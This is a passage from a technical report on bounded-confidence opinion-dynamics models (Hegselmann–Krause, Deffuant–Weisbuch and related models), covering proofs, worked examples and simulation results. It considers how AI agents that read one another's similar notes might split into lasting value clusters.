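# Bounded-confidence opinion dynamics and the splitting of AI agent populations into value clusters

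## Bounded-confidence models and the question they raise about AI agents

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they influence one another, and of what pattern of views a group has once they stop changing. Researchers mostly use very simple mathematical models, in which each member of the group is called an agent. An agent's position is a number (or a list of numbers) representing its view on some matter, and a fixed rule determines how that position changes each round.

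Bounded-confidence models are a family of opinion-dynamics models in which each agent averages its position only with positions close to its own. The largest difference in position at which one agent still takes another into account is called the confidence bound, or tolerance, and is usually written ε. With a large ε, the whole group tends to end in agreement. With a smaller ε it tends to split into two camps, and with a very small ε into many.

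Social scientists, mathematicians and physicists developed bounded-confidence models with people in mind, but the models are also relevant to groups of AI agents. An agent here is a language model that runs with its own instructions, context and memory and reads what other agents have written. If agents find one another's output by searching for text that resembles their own, they may never see the output of agents whose positions are far from theirs.

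### Repeated averaging and Abelson's question

The starting point is an older model, repeated averaging, which carries the name of the American statistician Morris DeGroot. He published it in 1974; the psychologist John French had worked out an early version in 1956. Write xᵢ(t) for the position of agent i in round t. Agent i gives every agent j, itself included, a weight aᵢⱼ that is zero or more. The weights of each agent add up to 1 and never change. In the next round the agent moves to the weighted average:

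xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Three agents, A, B and C, start with opinions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. In each round, A and C each give half their weight to their own opinion and half to B's, while B gives a third to each of the three. Their opinions are 0.30, 0.47 and 0.60 after one round and 0.38, 0.46 and 0.53 after two, and they eventually converge to about 0.457. A and C come to agree even though they give each other no weight, because each is influenced by B, who is influenced by both.

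As Flache, Mäs and colleagues (2017) explain in their review of the field, *Models of Social Influence*, this kind of averaging leads to consensus in groups of any size, as long as every agent influences every other, at least through intermediaries. Apart from odd exceptions, such as two agents who each adopt the other's position and so keep swapping forever, a group can stay divided only if it consists of completely separate parts.

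This is partly true of people. Flache and colleagues point out that groups do agree on many things, and that observers overlook this because nobody argues about them any more. But the result fits badly with the disputes that social scientists tend to study. Robert Abelson, a psychologist, knew from surveys of American communities that opinion on local controversies often formed two separate peaks, and in 1964 he showed that a very broad class of models could produce only agreement. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" to get the two peaks. According to Friedkin (2015), in *The Problem of Social Control and Coordination of Complex Systems in Sociology*, Abelson's own answer was a simulation in which the pattern of influence changed as the differences of opinion changed, an idea that bounded-confidence models use in an extreme form.

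### The two update rules

In 2002 Hegselmann and Krause, in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation*, gave a long account of a model that Ulrich Krause, a mathematician, had introduced in 1997. Rainer Hegselmann, his co-author, is a philosopher. Their model, the HK model for short, keeps the averaging but works out afresh in every round who counts. Let Iᵢ(t) be the set of agents whose positions differ from that of agent i by at most ε in round t:

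Iᵢ(t) = { j : |xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)| ≤ ε }

Agent i belongs to its own set. The rule is then

xᵢ(t+1) = (1 / |Iᵢ(t)|) · Σ xⱼ(t), with the sum over all j in Iᵢ(t),

where |Iᵢ(t)| is the number of agents in the set. In words: all agents move at once, each to the plain average of every position within its confidence bound.

In the earlier example, A, B and C start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If ε is 0.45, A is within ε of B but not of C, so it moves to the average of 0.2 and 0.4, which is 0.30. B is within ε of both and moves to 0.47. C is within ε of B only and moves to 0.60. This first round matches the DeGroot example. The three positions now span only 0.30, which is less than ε, so in the second round every agent averages over all three positions and they all move to 0.456. If ε is 0.25 and the starting positions are the same, A and B are within ε of each other and both move to 0.30, while C has no other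 agent within ε and stays at 0.8. The gap is now 0.5, twice the bound, so no agent will move again.

The weights and positions in this model depend on each other, which makes it nonlinear, so the standard matrix methods that settle the DeGroot case no longer apply. Hegselmann and Krause proved a few general results, including that positions in every group stop changing after finitely many rounds, but they used computer simulations to study most of their questions.

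A French group had arrived at much the same idea with a different pattern of contact. In 2000 Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, described agents who meet in pairs. The work had European funding from a project on agri-environmental policy, which was concerned with how farmers and institutions think. The physicist Gérard Weisbuch was one of the group, and the model has become known as the Deffuant–Weisbuch or DW model. In each step chance picks two agents, i and j. If their positions differ by less than ε, both move:

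xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ [xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

xⱼ(t+1) = xⱼ(t) + μ [xᵢ(t) − xⱼ(t)]

If the difference is larger than the threshold, neither agent changes its opinion. Otherwise, each agent moves toward the other by a fraction μ of the difference, where μ is between 0 and 0.5. At 0.5, the two meet in the middle. Deffuant and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that agents too far apart "do not even bother to discuss", perhaps because they do not understand each other, because their interests conflict or because of social pressure.

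A, B and C again start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, with ε at 0.45 and μ at 0.5. If A and B happen to meet first, they differ by 0.2, so both move to 0.30. C is then 0.5 away from each of them, which is more than ε, so the group stays split permanently. If B and C meet first, they differ by 0.4, so both move to 0.60. A is then 0.4 away from them, which is still within ε. Once A meets either one, all three positions lie within a range of 0.2, and the group ends in agreement at 0.467, the average of the starting positions. The order of meetings can therefore determine whether a group in the DW model agrees or splits. The HK model has no such randomness, because the starting positions and ε determine everything that follows.

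In both models, agents gather in clusters whose members hold the same or nearly the same position. Consensus is an end state with one cluster, polarization (as Hegselmann and Krause use the word) is one with two large clusters, and fragmentation is one with more than two. Usage varies, however. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by physicists and social scientists, counts any division into distinct groups as fragmentation and keeps "polarization" for the case in which most agents sit near the two ends of the scale. Neither the HK nor the DW model can push agents outwards in that way, because an average always lies between the positions that go into it. Bounded confidence can make a disagreement permanent, but it cannot move any agent outside the range in which the group started.

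Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, produced lasting disagreement in another way. They kept the weights fixed but gave each agent a permanent attachment to its starting position. An agent's new position is gᵢ xᵢ(0) plus (1 − gᵢ) times the weighted average of the group, where gᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attachment. Friedkin later showed that such attachment is enough to produce two camps in a connected group without a confidence bound.

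### What a position is for an AI agent

Training sets a language model's internal numbers, called weights (unrelated to the weights in DeGroot's formula), and in ordinary use these stay the same from one conversation to the next. The text the model receives, called the context, varies. It contains the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the surrounding software has fetched. Many agents also have a memory, a file or database in which the software saves notes, some of which it later copies back into the context. Two agents that run on the same model can therefore answer the same question differently, and one agent can answer it differently in June than in May without retraining.

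Suppose a hundred agents settle refund claims for different shops and can read one another's notes on past cases. An agent's position is the share of doubtful claims it grants, from 0 to 1. An agent at 0.4 reads notes from agents at 0.6 and grants a few more claims than it used to. It saves notes on those decisions and will read them again next week. Its position has moved, as the models define it.

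A language model may not change its opinion by averaging. An agent in the HK model computes a mean, but when a language model reads five notes and writes a sixth, nothing guarantees that the sixth lies between the other five. In discussing how to measure disagreement in written opinions, Starnini and colleagues note that one can define a distance between two texts, but that it does not always make sense to average them. A bounded-confidence model's use of distance therefore carries over to text more easily than its use of averaging.

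### Opinions and values

The mathematics is the same for opinions and values, so a proof about the HK model holds whatever its numbers represent. Flache and colleagues use "opinion" as a general word for whatever social influence changes. In their example of driving on a motorway, an opinion could be a belief about how fast the traffic moves, an attitude to driving at that speed, or the person's own driving speed. Starnini and colleagues say that researchers often formalize personal values in much the same way as opinions.

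Opinions and values differ greatly in practice. An opinion is a view on a particular question, and an agent can drop it when new evidence arrives. A value is a standing preference about outcomes or conduct that bears on many questions at once. For example, a refund agent may have an opinion about whether a certain parcel went missing. Its values determine whether it gives the benefit of the doubt to the customer or the shop, which will affect thousands of parcels.

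A value cluster is a cluster whose members share a position on what to prefer or how to act, and who keep that position after the conversation that produced it ends. The second condition is easy to take for granted in people, but it is hard for AI agents to meet. Ten agents may agree on a policy in an afternoon, but if the policy exists only in their contexts, it is lost when the software restarts them with fresh contexts. To last, it has to be saved in their memories, their instructions or other stored text that they will read again.

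### Similar reading as a confidence bound

An agent's exposure rule determines which other agents' output it gets to read. In the HK model as Hegselmann and Krause describe it, an agent sees the opinions of the whole group and disregards those too far from its own. For an AI agent, the filtering can happen before it reads anything. If the software fetches only notes that resemble the agent's own, notes from distant agents never enter its context and so cannot influence it. The formula represents both cases the same way, by giving the distant agent a weight of zero.

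Flache and colleagues describe a similar pair of causes among people. Some people discount views that clash with their own. Others rarely meet such views, because schools, neighbourhoods and workplaces bring similar people together. The distinction matters in practice for AI agents because an operator can widen every agent's search in an afternoon, while changing how a model responds to unwelcome arguments probably takes more work.

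A search filter is only loosely like a confidence bound, though, because similar text can express different positions. Two notes with opposite verdicts on the same refund claim may share nearly all their words.

There are also reasons to doubt that AI agents would split at all. Agents that run on the same model share the same training, so they may tend to move toward the same position whatever they read. They may also start close together, and in the HK model a group whose starting positions all lie within ε of one another agrees after one round. If AI agents do differ for a long time, the cause may be their instructions, which return to the context unchanged in every session and act much like the permanent attachment to initial opinions in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. A lasting difference between two groups of agents therefore does not prove that filtering produced it.

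Deffuant and colleagues, by contrast, concluded from their simulations that the exchange of opinions can itself cut the links between clusters. Their agents had no conflicting interests or different experiences of the outside world, and all of them were connected at the start, directly or through others. If this carries over to AI agents, those with the same model and the same task would need only some initial spread in their positions and a habit of reading what is close to their own to split into clusters. Could AI agents that find and filter one another's output by similarity settle into lasting groups with different values?

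## What has been proved about when groups merge or split

In a bounded-confidence model, groups can separate and never influence each other again. The proof is short when positions lie on a line. Mathematicians have also proved limits on how long the HK process can take to stop when all agents share one confidence bound. Some of these results fail when positions have several dimensions or when agents have different bounds, and both conditions are likely for AI agents with values.

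One agent "hears" another if their positions differ by at most ε. Most examples below use ε = 1, which only sets the unit of measurement, because multiplying all the positions and ε by the same factor changes nothing else.

### A gap on a line never closes

If two agents at neighbouring positions a and b, with a below b, are more than ε apart, then no agent at or below a influences any agent at or above b, or the reverse. Each lower agent averages only positions of at most a, so its new position is also at most a. In the same way, every upper agent stays at or above b. The gap therefore cannot narrow in this round or, by the same reasoning, in any later one. The proof also covers the DW model, because two agents from opposite sides leave each other unchanged when they meet.

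A gap wider than ε never closes if it lies between neighbours in the line, but two agents that far apart can still come to agree if others lie between them. In listing their model's properties, Hegselmann and Krause say that a split between two agents lasts forever, and they define a split as any difference greater than ε. Taken literally, this is wrong. In the earlier example with ε at 0.45, A and C start more than ε apart, yet B brings them into agreement.

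*On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity* (Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis, 2008) gives a short proof that the HK process always stops, using the fact that the agents never change their order. If A is below B, then any agents that only A hears lie below those that both hear, and any that only B hears lie above them, so A's average cannot exceed B's. The lowest agent has nobody below it, so it can only move up or stay. It can never pass the highest starting position, so it must approach a limit.

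The agents that approach this same limit form a group. If the next agent above them stayed within ε of the group's top member forever, it would keep pulling that member up and away from the limit, which is a contradiction. So a gap wider than ε eventually opens between them and never closes. The agents below the gap no longer interact with those above it, and the same argument applies to the agents above. Once all the members of a group are within ε of one another, they compute the same average, move there together and stop.

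When all agents have the same confidence bound ε, every finite group in the HK model stops changing after finitely many rounds, in clusters more than ε apart. This report uses the same rule as *On the 2R conjecture for multi-agent systems*, by Blondel and two colleagues, in which agents listen to each other if they differ by at most ε. Where the same three mathematicians instead require a difference strictly less than ε, the clusters are at least ε apart. The group has to be finite, since they also describe an infinite population in which every agent moves up by the same amount in every round and never stops.

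The theorem does not give the number of clusters. Wedin's master's thesis, *Results on the Hegselmann-Krause Model in Opinion Dynamics*, lists as an open problem determining which starting positions lead to consensus and how many clusters form when they do not. For most starting positions, the only way to find out is to run the process.

### Four agents agree and six split

A group can reach consensus only if its starting positions form an unbroken chain, in which each agent hears the next one along. Hegselmann and Krause report that for two, three or four agents an unbroken chain is also enough. Kurz (2025), in *Equivalent bounded confidence processes*, works through the case of four agents at 2, 3, 4 and 5 with ε = 1. In the first round, the two inner agents stay where they are because their neighbours on either side are equally far away. The outer agents have a neighbour on one side only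 and move to 2.5 and 4.5. The positions are 2.75, 3.17, 3.83 and 4.25 after two rounds, and 2.96, 3.25, 3.75 and 4.04 after three. In the fourth round, each inner agent hears all the others and moves to 3.5, while the outer two move to 3.32 and 3.68. All four reach 3.5 in the fifth round.

Six agents at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 begin in the same way but end differently:

| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 6 |
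|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.17 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.83 | 4.25 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.31 | 2.06 | 2.94 | 3.69 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 1.13 | 1.44 | 2.10 | 2.90 | 3.56 | 3.87 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.89 | 3.11 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

After four rounds the two middle agents are 0.80 apart, down from 1 at the start. But agent 1 is now within reach of agent 3. Agent 3 hears two agents below it and only one above, so averaging moves it down to 1.89. Agent 4 moves up to 3.11 for the same reason. The two are now 1.21 apart and the split is permanent. One round later there are two clusters of three.

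Under DeGroot's fixed weights, six agents connected in this way would agree. In the HK model, averaging can move neighboring agents too far apart to influence each other. So if a hundred refund agents read only notes close to their own, they may not reach agreement even if a chain of overlaps initially connects them all.

Longer chains split into more clusters. Wedin and a co-author proved that in a long chain of agents spaced exactly ε apart, three agents break off at each end every five rounds. A chain of sixty agents ends up as twenty clusters of three.

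An extra agent can also break up a group that would have agreed. Agents at 0, 1, 2 and 3 form a chain and end at 1.5. Wedin's example adds a fifth agent at 0.5. The agent at 1 now hears two agents below it and one above, so it moves down to 0.875, while the agent at 2 stays at 2. The gap between them is now 1.125, too wide for them to hear each other, and the group ends in two clusters at 0.625 and 2.25. If the fifth agent starts at 4 instead, all five agree, although they start across a wider range.

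Kurz proved that, for a given set of starting positions, the outcome changes at only finitely many values of ε, and that between consecutive values the whole process is identical, round by round. The four agents at 2, 3, 4 and 5 never move if ε is below 1. They take the five rounds described above if ε is at least 1 but less than 13/12, and four rounds if ε is exactly 13/12. Close to one of these values, a tiny error can change the outcome. Wedin found that with agents at multiples of 0.2 and a bound of 1, rounding can make a computer program treat two agents exactly 1 apart as out of each other's reach, and the simulation may then diverge from the true process.

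### How long the process can take

According to Kurz, the HK process with n agents stops in fewer than 4n(n² + 1) rounds, whatever the starting positions and ε. For a hundred agents, that limit is about four million rounds. Wedin explains that two groups of researchers independently proved limits of this kind by looking at the outermost agents. Unless these agents separate from the rest or are joined by others, they must move inwards by at least roughly 1/n² in at least every other round. With ε = 1, an unbroken chain of n agents is less than n long, so this inward movement can last for at most on the order of n³ rounds.

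Wedin and his co-author also found starting positions for which the number of rounds grows as n². In these, n + 1 agents form a chain spaced 1 apart, and at each end another n agents share a single position 1/n beyond the chain. The agents in each bunch hear only one agent outside it, and because that agent is so close, they move only about 1/n² per round. They have to cover a fixed distance before they hear anyone else. Wedin conjectures that no group can take longer than order n², but nobody has proved it, so the worst case lies between n² and n³.

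Random starting positions lead to much shorter runs, which averaged fewer than 50 rounds in Wedin's simulations with up to 2,000 agents. The process is guaranteed to stop after finitely many rounds only if every agent is connected to every other. *On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri, 2019) studies agents on a fixed network, where two agents influence each other only if they are connected and within ε of each other. Positions still converge, but if even one pair is unconnected, there are some starting positions from which the agents keep approaching their final positions without ever reaching them.

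### Pairwise meetings keep the average

In the DW model, two agents who move toward each other move by the same amount. As Starnini and colleagues note, this leaves the pair's average unchanged. The average of the whole group therefore never changes either. If the group reaches consensus, it does so at the average of its starting positions.

When all agents have the same bound, a short calculation shows that their positions settle. When two agents at distance d meet and move, the sum of the squares of all positions falls by 2μ(1 − μ)d². That sum cannot drop below zero, so agents more than 0.01 apart can meet and move only a limited number of times. Every pair keeps meeting at random, so eventually every pair is either at most 0.01 apart or farther apart than the bound. The same holds for any smaller distance. The agents therefore end up in tight groups separated by permanent gaps, and the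 members of each group converge on its average, usually without reaching it exactly.

The HK model does not preserve the average opinion. With ε at 0.45, A, B and C started with an average of 0.467 and agreed on 0.456. The average shifted because B hears more agents than A or C does, so the three starting positions do not count equally.

If AI agents met in pairs and compromised evenly, they could split into clusters or reach agreement, but their average position could not become more lenient or more strict. A steady drift in that average would point to something other than even compromise, such as a shared tendency from the underlying model.

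### Agents with different bounds

Agents may also differ in how much disagreement they tolerate, so that A hears B while B does not hear A. Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model*, proved that every agent's position in the DW model converges with probability one, whatever the bounds and however far each agent moves at a meeting, although convergence can be arbitrarily slow. *Convergence Properties of the Heterogeneous Deffuant-Weisbuch Model* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, covers agents who move at least halfway toward each other. If their starting positions can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, consensus is certain exactly when the largest bound is at least 1. One agent who listens to everybody is enough, because it can move close enough to a less tolerant agent to be heard and then draw that agent along.

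The HK model is harder to analyze. Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin (2026), in *Non-freezing of the proximity digraph and non-pseudostable convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann–Krause models*, point out that with unequal bounds agents can change their order and the process need not stop in finite time. Etesami and Başar (2014), in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Hegselmann-Krause Model for Opinion Dynamics in Finite Dimensions*, give an example with three agents. Two, at −1 and 1, have bounds so small that they hear only themselves. The third starts at 1/3 and hears all three. It moves to 1/9 after one round and 1/27 after two, and keeps approaching 0 without ever reaching it.

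In that example the positions at least converge. In 2012 Anahita Mirtabatabaei and Francesco Bullo conjectured that positions always converge, and for 14 years there were only partial results. Su and Yu (2016), in *Partial Convergence of Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proved that some agents always settle in finite time, and that all do if they start close enough together or if the bounds are large enough.

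The conjecture is false. *Heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics Need Not Converge* (Etesami and Touri, October 2026) gives a counterexample in which six agents repeat a ten-round cycle forever. Two agents at 0 and 1 have tiny bounds and never move. Two agents with a bound of 0.25 start near 0.139 and 0.861, and two with a bound of 0.59 start at 0.4 and 0.6. Everything is symmetrical about 0.5, so following the lower half is enough.

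At first the agent at 0.4 hears everyone except the agent at 1, and the average of those five positions is 0.4, so it stays there. The agent at 0.139 hears only itself and the agent at 0, so it halves its position every round. Its mirror image moves toward 1 at the same pace. After four rounds the mirror image is more than 0.59 away from the agent at 0.4, so that agent stops hearing it and drops to about 0.25. The middle agent is now within 0.25 of the lower agent, which has moved close to 0, and draws it back up. As the lower agent rises, its mirror image comes down from near 1 until the middle agent hears it again and jumps back to 0.4. By then the lower agent is at 0.139, too far from 0.4 to hear the middle agent, and the cycle starts again.

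Starting positions close to these lead to the same cycle, so the cycle does not depend on exact numbers. In *Non-convergence in heterogeneous Hegselmann-Krause dynamics* (2026), Hegarty, Ognissanti and Wedin found a similar cycle, with 53 agents and a period of 55 rounds, for agents that differ in how far their influence reaches instead of how far they listen. They expect endless cycling to have a probability above zero for any reasonable way of choosing starting positions at random. It is not known how high that probability is, how few agents or different bounds are needed for endless cycling, or whether positions can also keep changing forever without repeating.

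These cycles arise when all agents move at once. *Multidimensional Opinion Dynamics with Heterogeneous Bounded Confidences and Random Interactions* (2024) covers agents with unequal bounds that interact at random. Under a condition on how the random interactions are chosen, positions settle in finite time with probability one, and any two different final positions are further apart than the larger of the two agents' bounds. AI agents that read and write on their own schedules look more like this case than the synchronized one, so they seem unlikely to cycle endlessly in this way.

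### Positions with several dimensions

The proof about gaps relies on the agents standing in a line and fails in a plane, as an example with three agents shows. With equal bounds of ε = 1 again, two agents start at (−0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0) and a third at (0, 0.9). The first two are exactly 1 apart and hear each other. The third is about 1.03 from each of them, too far for either to hear it or be heard by it. In the first round the first two agents meet at (0, 0), which is 0.9 from the third, so in the second round all three move to (0, 0.3).

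In two or more dimensions, the average of a group can be closer to an outsider than any member is, because the members may surround a point that none of them occupies. This cannot happen on a line. Suppose one dimension measures how lenient a refund agent is and the other measures how readily it offers compensation. Two agents compromise on leniency, which brings them within reach of a third agent that already had their average leniency and differs only on compensation. This happens without any agent becoming more tolerant or carrying messages between the two sides.

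A stricter condition guarantees a lasting split. If a rubber band were stretched around each group's positions, the two bands would have to be more than ε apart at their nearest point. Members who hear only their own group always average to a position inside its band, so the two groups never hear each other. In the example, the band around the first two agents is the line between them, which passes within 0.9 of the third. The condition also means that a gap wider than ε on any single dimension is permanent, even if the groups agree on everything else. Splits that combine several moderate differences are less secure.

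In several dimensions, the final state is much the same as on a line. If all agents have the same confidence bound ε, the process still stops in finite time, with clusters more than ε apart. Parasnis and colleagues put the worst-case number of rounds for n agents between order n² and order n⁴. Unlike on a line, though, when positions cover several values, two groups of AI agents that are currently too far apart to influence each other will not necessarily stay apart.

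The choice of distance measure also matters. Kurz notes that there is only one on a line, apart from the unit used, but infinitely many in several dimensions. If the distance between two agents is their largest difference on any single dimension, the third agent in the example is 0.9 from both of the others and hears them from the start.

### A newcomer between two clusters

The theorems so far assume a fixed group, but operators often add AI agents, and a new agent between two clusters may hear both. Blondel and colleagues studied when two clusters stay separate after such an addition. They gave each agent a weight that sets its influence, which can be arbitrarily small for a newcomer. To test a state's stability, they add a newcomer at any opinion, let the process run until it stops, and then remove the newcomer. The original state is stable if the resulting change shrinks to zero as the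 newcomer's weight does.

Let W be the weight of the larger cluster and w that of the smaller, which is simply the number of agents in each if all count equally, and let d be the distance between the two clusters. With ε = 1, the clusters are stable if

d > 1 + w/W.

A light newcomer that hears both clusters moves almost exactly to their weighted average, which is dW/(w + W) from the smaller cluster. If this distance is more than 1, which happens exactly when d is greater than 1 + w/W, the newcomer no longer hears the smaller cluster and joins the larger one. If d is smaller, the newcomer continues to hear both clusters and gradually draws them together until they hear each other and merge.

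The six agents in the earlier example ended in two clusters of three, 1.66 apart. This split would be permanent if no agent were added, but it is unstable, because clusters of equal weight must be more than 2 apart to be stable. If one agent is added at 2.5, it is 0.83 from each cluster and stays in the middle, while the clusters move to 1.88 and 3.12 in the first round and to 2.03 and 2.97 in the second. The clusters are then 0.93 apart, close enough for their agents to hear each other, and in the third round all seven agents reach 2.5.

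Two clusters of unequal size are harder to merge than two equal ones the same distance apart. If 100 agents are at 0 and another 100 are at 1.5, one newcomer at 0.75 will eventually unite them. If 300 agents are at 0 instead, the condition for stability requires a distance of only 1.33, so the split is stable. The newcomer moves to about 0.38 in its first round, loses contact with the smaller cluster and ends up with the majority. At distances greater than 2, no single agent can hear both clusters at once, whatever their sizes.

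Merging can also take a long time. Suppose 100 agents sit at −1, another 100 at 1, and one at 0. The lone agent pulls each cluster inwards by less than 0.01 per round, so it takes 70 rounds before the two clusters are close enough to influence each other. After 50 rounds, they are still 1.2 apart and look settled. In *On the 2R conjecture for multi-agent systems*, Blondel and colleagues show the same effect in a plane with 1,000 agents at random starting positions. Two clusters with a few stragglers between them are still separate after 12 rounds but have merged by round 20.

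In large populations there are usually some stragglers of this kind. Blondel and colleagues drew 501 starting positions from an uneven distribution and got two clusters of 152 and 349 agents, 1.40 bounds apart, slightly less than the 1.44 needed for stability. With 5,001 agents from the same distribution, two clusters began to form, but a few agents between them pulled them together. Blondel and colleagues conjecture that as the number of agents grows, the probability of ending in a stable state approaches 1, provided the starting positions come from a continuous distribution without gaps. If so, clusters of equal size in a large population should end up at least two bounds apart. In simulations with evenly spread starting positions, the usual distance is about 2.2 bounds, and nobody has proved why.

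## Simulations of how tolerance sets the number of clusters

Since the theorems do not give the number of clusters, researchers run the models at a range of tolerances and plot the results in a bifurcation diagram. The horizontal axis is the tolerance ε, the vertical axis is position, and each value of ε has one mark for each final cluster. A single mark means consensus. A bifurcation is a point where one line of marks splits into several.

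### How researchers make the diagrams

One way to study how tolerance sets the number of clusters is to simulate individual agents. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues (2001) placed 1,000 agents at random positions between 0 and 1, ran the DW model and counted the clusters, using 250 samples (*Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*). Random differences between samples make the relationship between tolerance and the number of clusters harder to see.

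In *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence*, Lorenz (2007) removed the randomness by tracking the share of a very large population holding each opinion instead of tracking individual agents. He divided the opinion scale from 0 to 1 into 1,001 classes and gave each the same initial share. In the HK version, the share in each class moves every round to the average position of everyone within ε. If that average falls between two classes, the share divides between them, with more going to the nearer one. In the DW version, the shares move as they would on average if pairs met at random. The run ends when every cluster is at most ε wide and lies more than ε from the next.

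These diagrams show what follows from an update rule and a set of starting positions. They use no observations of people or AI agents, so they are not evidence that either follows the rule.

### Pairwise meetings give about 1/(2ε) large clusters

In the DW model, everyone ends in one cluster if ε is at least 0.5. Below that, two tiny clusters appear near the ends of the scale, but nearly all agents gather in the middle. At about 0.27, the central cluster divides into two large ones. As ε falls further, a new central cluster grows between them and later divides, and the sequence repeats over shorter and shorter ranges of ε.

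The tiny clusters form because agents meet at random. An agent near 0 may go without a meeting while its neighbours move inwards, and by the time it is picked, no other agent is within ε of it. In simulations with few agents, these clusters often do not appear or consist of a single agent, which Deffuant and colleagues left out of their counts. The tiny clusters shrink as ε falls from 0.35 to 0.27, so within that range the central cluster is largest just before it divides.

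Weisbuch and colleagues found that the number of large clusters is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε), which gives two clusters at ε = 0.2 and five at ε = 0.1. Intuitively, a cluster draws in agents from up to about ε on either side, so it clears a stretch about 2ε long. The rule puts the change from one cluster to two at ε = 0.25, close to the 0.27 in Lorenz's diagram.

For small ε, Weisbuch and colleagues also give an equation for how clusters begin to form. Let ρ be the density of agents at position x, and μ the fraction of the difference that each agent moves at a meeting. Then

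∂ρ/∂t = −(ε³/2) · μ(1 − μ) · ∂²(ρ²)/∂x²

At a peak in the density, the second derivative is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and the peak grows, while in a valley the density falls. This is the reverse of how heat spreads, so small initial differences in density grow until only narrow peaks remain. μ mostly affects how long this takes, though Lorenz notes that smaller steps also reduce the tiny outlying clusters.

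### Simultaneous averaging gives consensus from about 0.19

The HK model does not produce the small clusters near the ends of the scale, because every agent moves in every round and none are left behind. It also reaches consensus at lower tolerances, down to about 0.19 in Lorenz's computation.

Another group of researchers had put the limit at about 0.22. Lorenz suggests the results differ because that group let positions change continuously instead of in rounds, and because it used 1,000 classes instead of 1,001. With an odd number of classes, the agents in the centre collect in one middle class and can only move together, whereas with an even number they sit in two neighbouring classes, which outside clusters can pull apart.

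Deffuant (2024), in *Complex Transitions of the Bounded Confidence Model*, ran the HK model with odd and even numbers of classes. His scale runs from −1 to 1, so his tolerances have to be halved for comparison. After halving, consensus first fails at about 0.191 with an odd number and about 0.198 with an even one. Whether the number is odd or even therefore seems to explain only a small part of the gap between 0.19 and 0.22. In the DW model, this choice made no difference.

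Between 0.19 and 0.27, the same tolerance can therefore produce consensus in the HK model and two camps in the DW model, partly because agents in the middle behave differently. In the earlier example with ε = 1, a single HK agent at 0.75 can unite two equal clusters at 0 and 1.5 because it averages both at once. In the DW model, the same agent meets only one other at a time. If it meets an agent at 0 and they compromise halfway, it moves to 0.375. It is then 1.125 from the other cluster, which is beyond the tolerance of 1, so it can no longer connect the two.

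An AI agent that reads many notes before writing its own behaves more like an agent in the HK model, while one that deals with a single counterpart at a time behaves more like an agent in the DW model. With a tolerance of 0.25 and evenly spread starting positions, a large group that followed the HK rules exactly would agree, while one that followed the DW rules exactly would split into two clusters. In intermediate models, a fixed number of agents meet and average their positions at each step. According to Lorenz, simulations suggest that the change from one pattern to the other is gradual.

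The 2R conjecture is that evenly spread HK agents generally end in clusters about 2R apart, where R is the confidence bound. Lorenz (2006), in *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics*, simulated a population spread evenly from 0 with no upper limit, so that clusters formed one after another from the lower end. With a bound of 100 classes, the first two clusters were 2.29 bounds apart and the ninth and tenth were 2.20 apart. Wedin lists the conjecture as an open question, along with the exact tolerance at which evenly spread agents stop reaching consensus.

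### Consensus can return at a lower tolerance

In Lorenz's 2006 diagram for the HK model, lowering tolerance sometimes reduces the number of clusters. Just below a tolerance of 0.19, the population splits into two large clusters with a tiny one between them, but consensus returns at 0.174. Between 0.174 and 0.152, the outcome switches irregularly between consensus and three clusters. Below 0.152, there are three clusters again.

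A run with ε at 0.17 shows how this happens. After eight rounds there are three large groups, one in the centre and one on each side. Between the central group and each outer group is a small group that hears both. These small groups draw the outer ones inwards, so slowly that the arrangement looks settled, until everyone merges. Slightly higher tolerances remove the agents who would have connected the two sides, leaving only a tiny central group between two large clusters, just too far from both to interact with either.

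Because the small groups carry so little weight, merging takes a very long time. The longest run in Lorenz's 2007 diagram lasted 21,431 rounds, compared with an average of fewer than 50 in Wedin's simulations with random starting positions. Anyone who stopped such a run after a hundred rounds could mistake a population on its way to consensus for one that had split permanently. Lorenz suspects that the researchers who found the limit of 0.22 did not see consensus return partly because their stopping rule ignored very small movements.

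The number of agents also matters. Lorenz found that consensus returned with 1,001 evenly spaced agents but not with 101. Hegselmann had guessed in 2004 that at any tolerance, a large enough number of evenly spaced agents might reach consensus. Lorenz did not disprove this, but he thinks it is probably wrong because clusters kept forming at the end of the scale even when the tolerance was 500 times the spacing between agents.

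Small asymmetries in the starting opinions can prevent the return of consensus. Deffuant changed the starting share of each class near the centre by a random amount of up to 0.1 percent. At tolerances between about 0.149 and 0.175, roughly where Lorenz had seen consensus return, the population then usually ended in two clusters of unequal size, or sometimes in three. The imbalance brings one outer cluster within reach of the central one first, and the two merge too far to that side of the centre for the other outer cluster to join them. A real group is never perfectly symmetrical, so Lorenz's diagram is a poor guide to what would happen at these tolerances.

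### Hegselmann's re-examination

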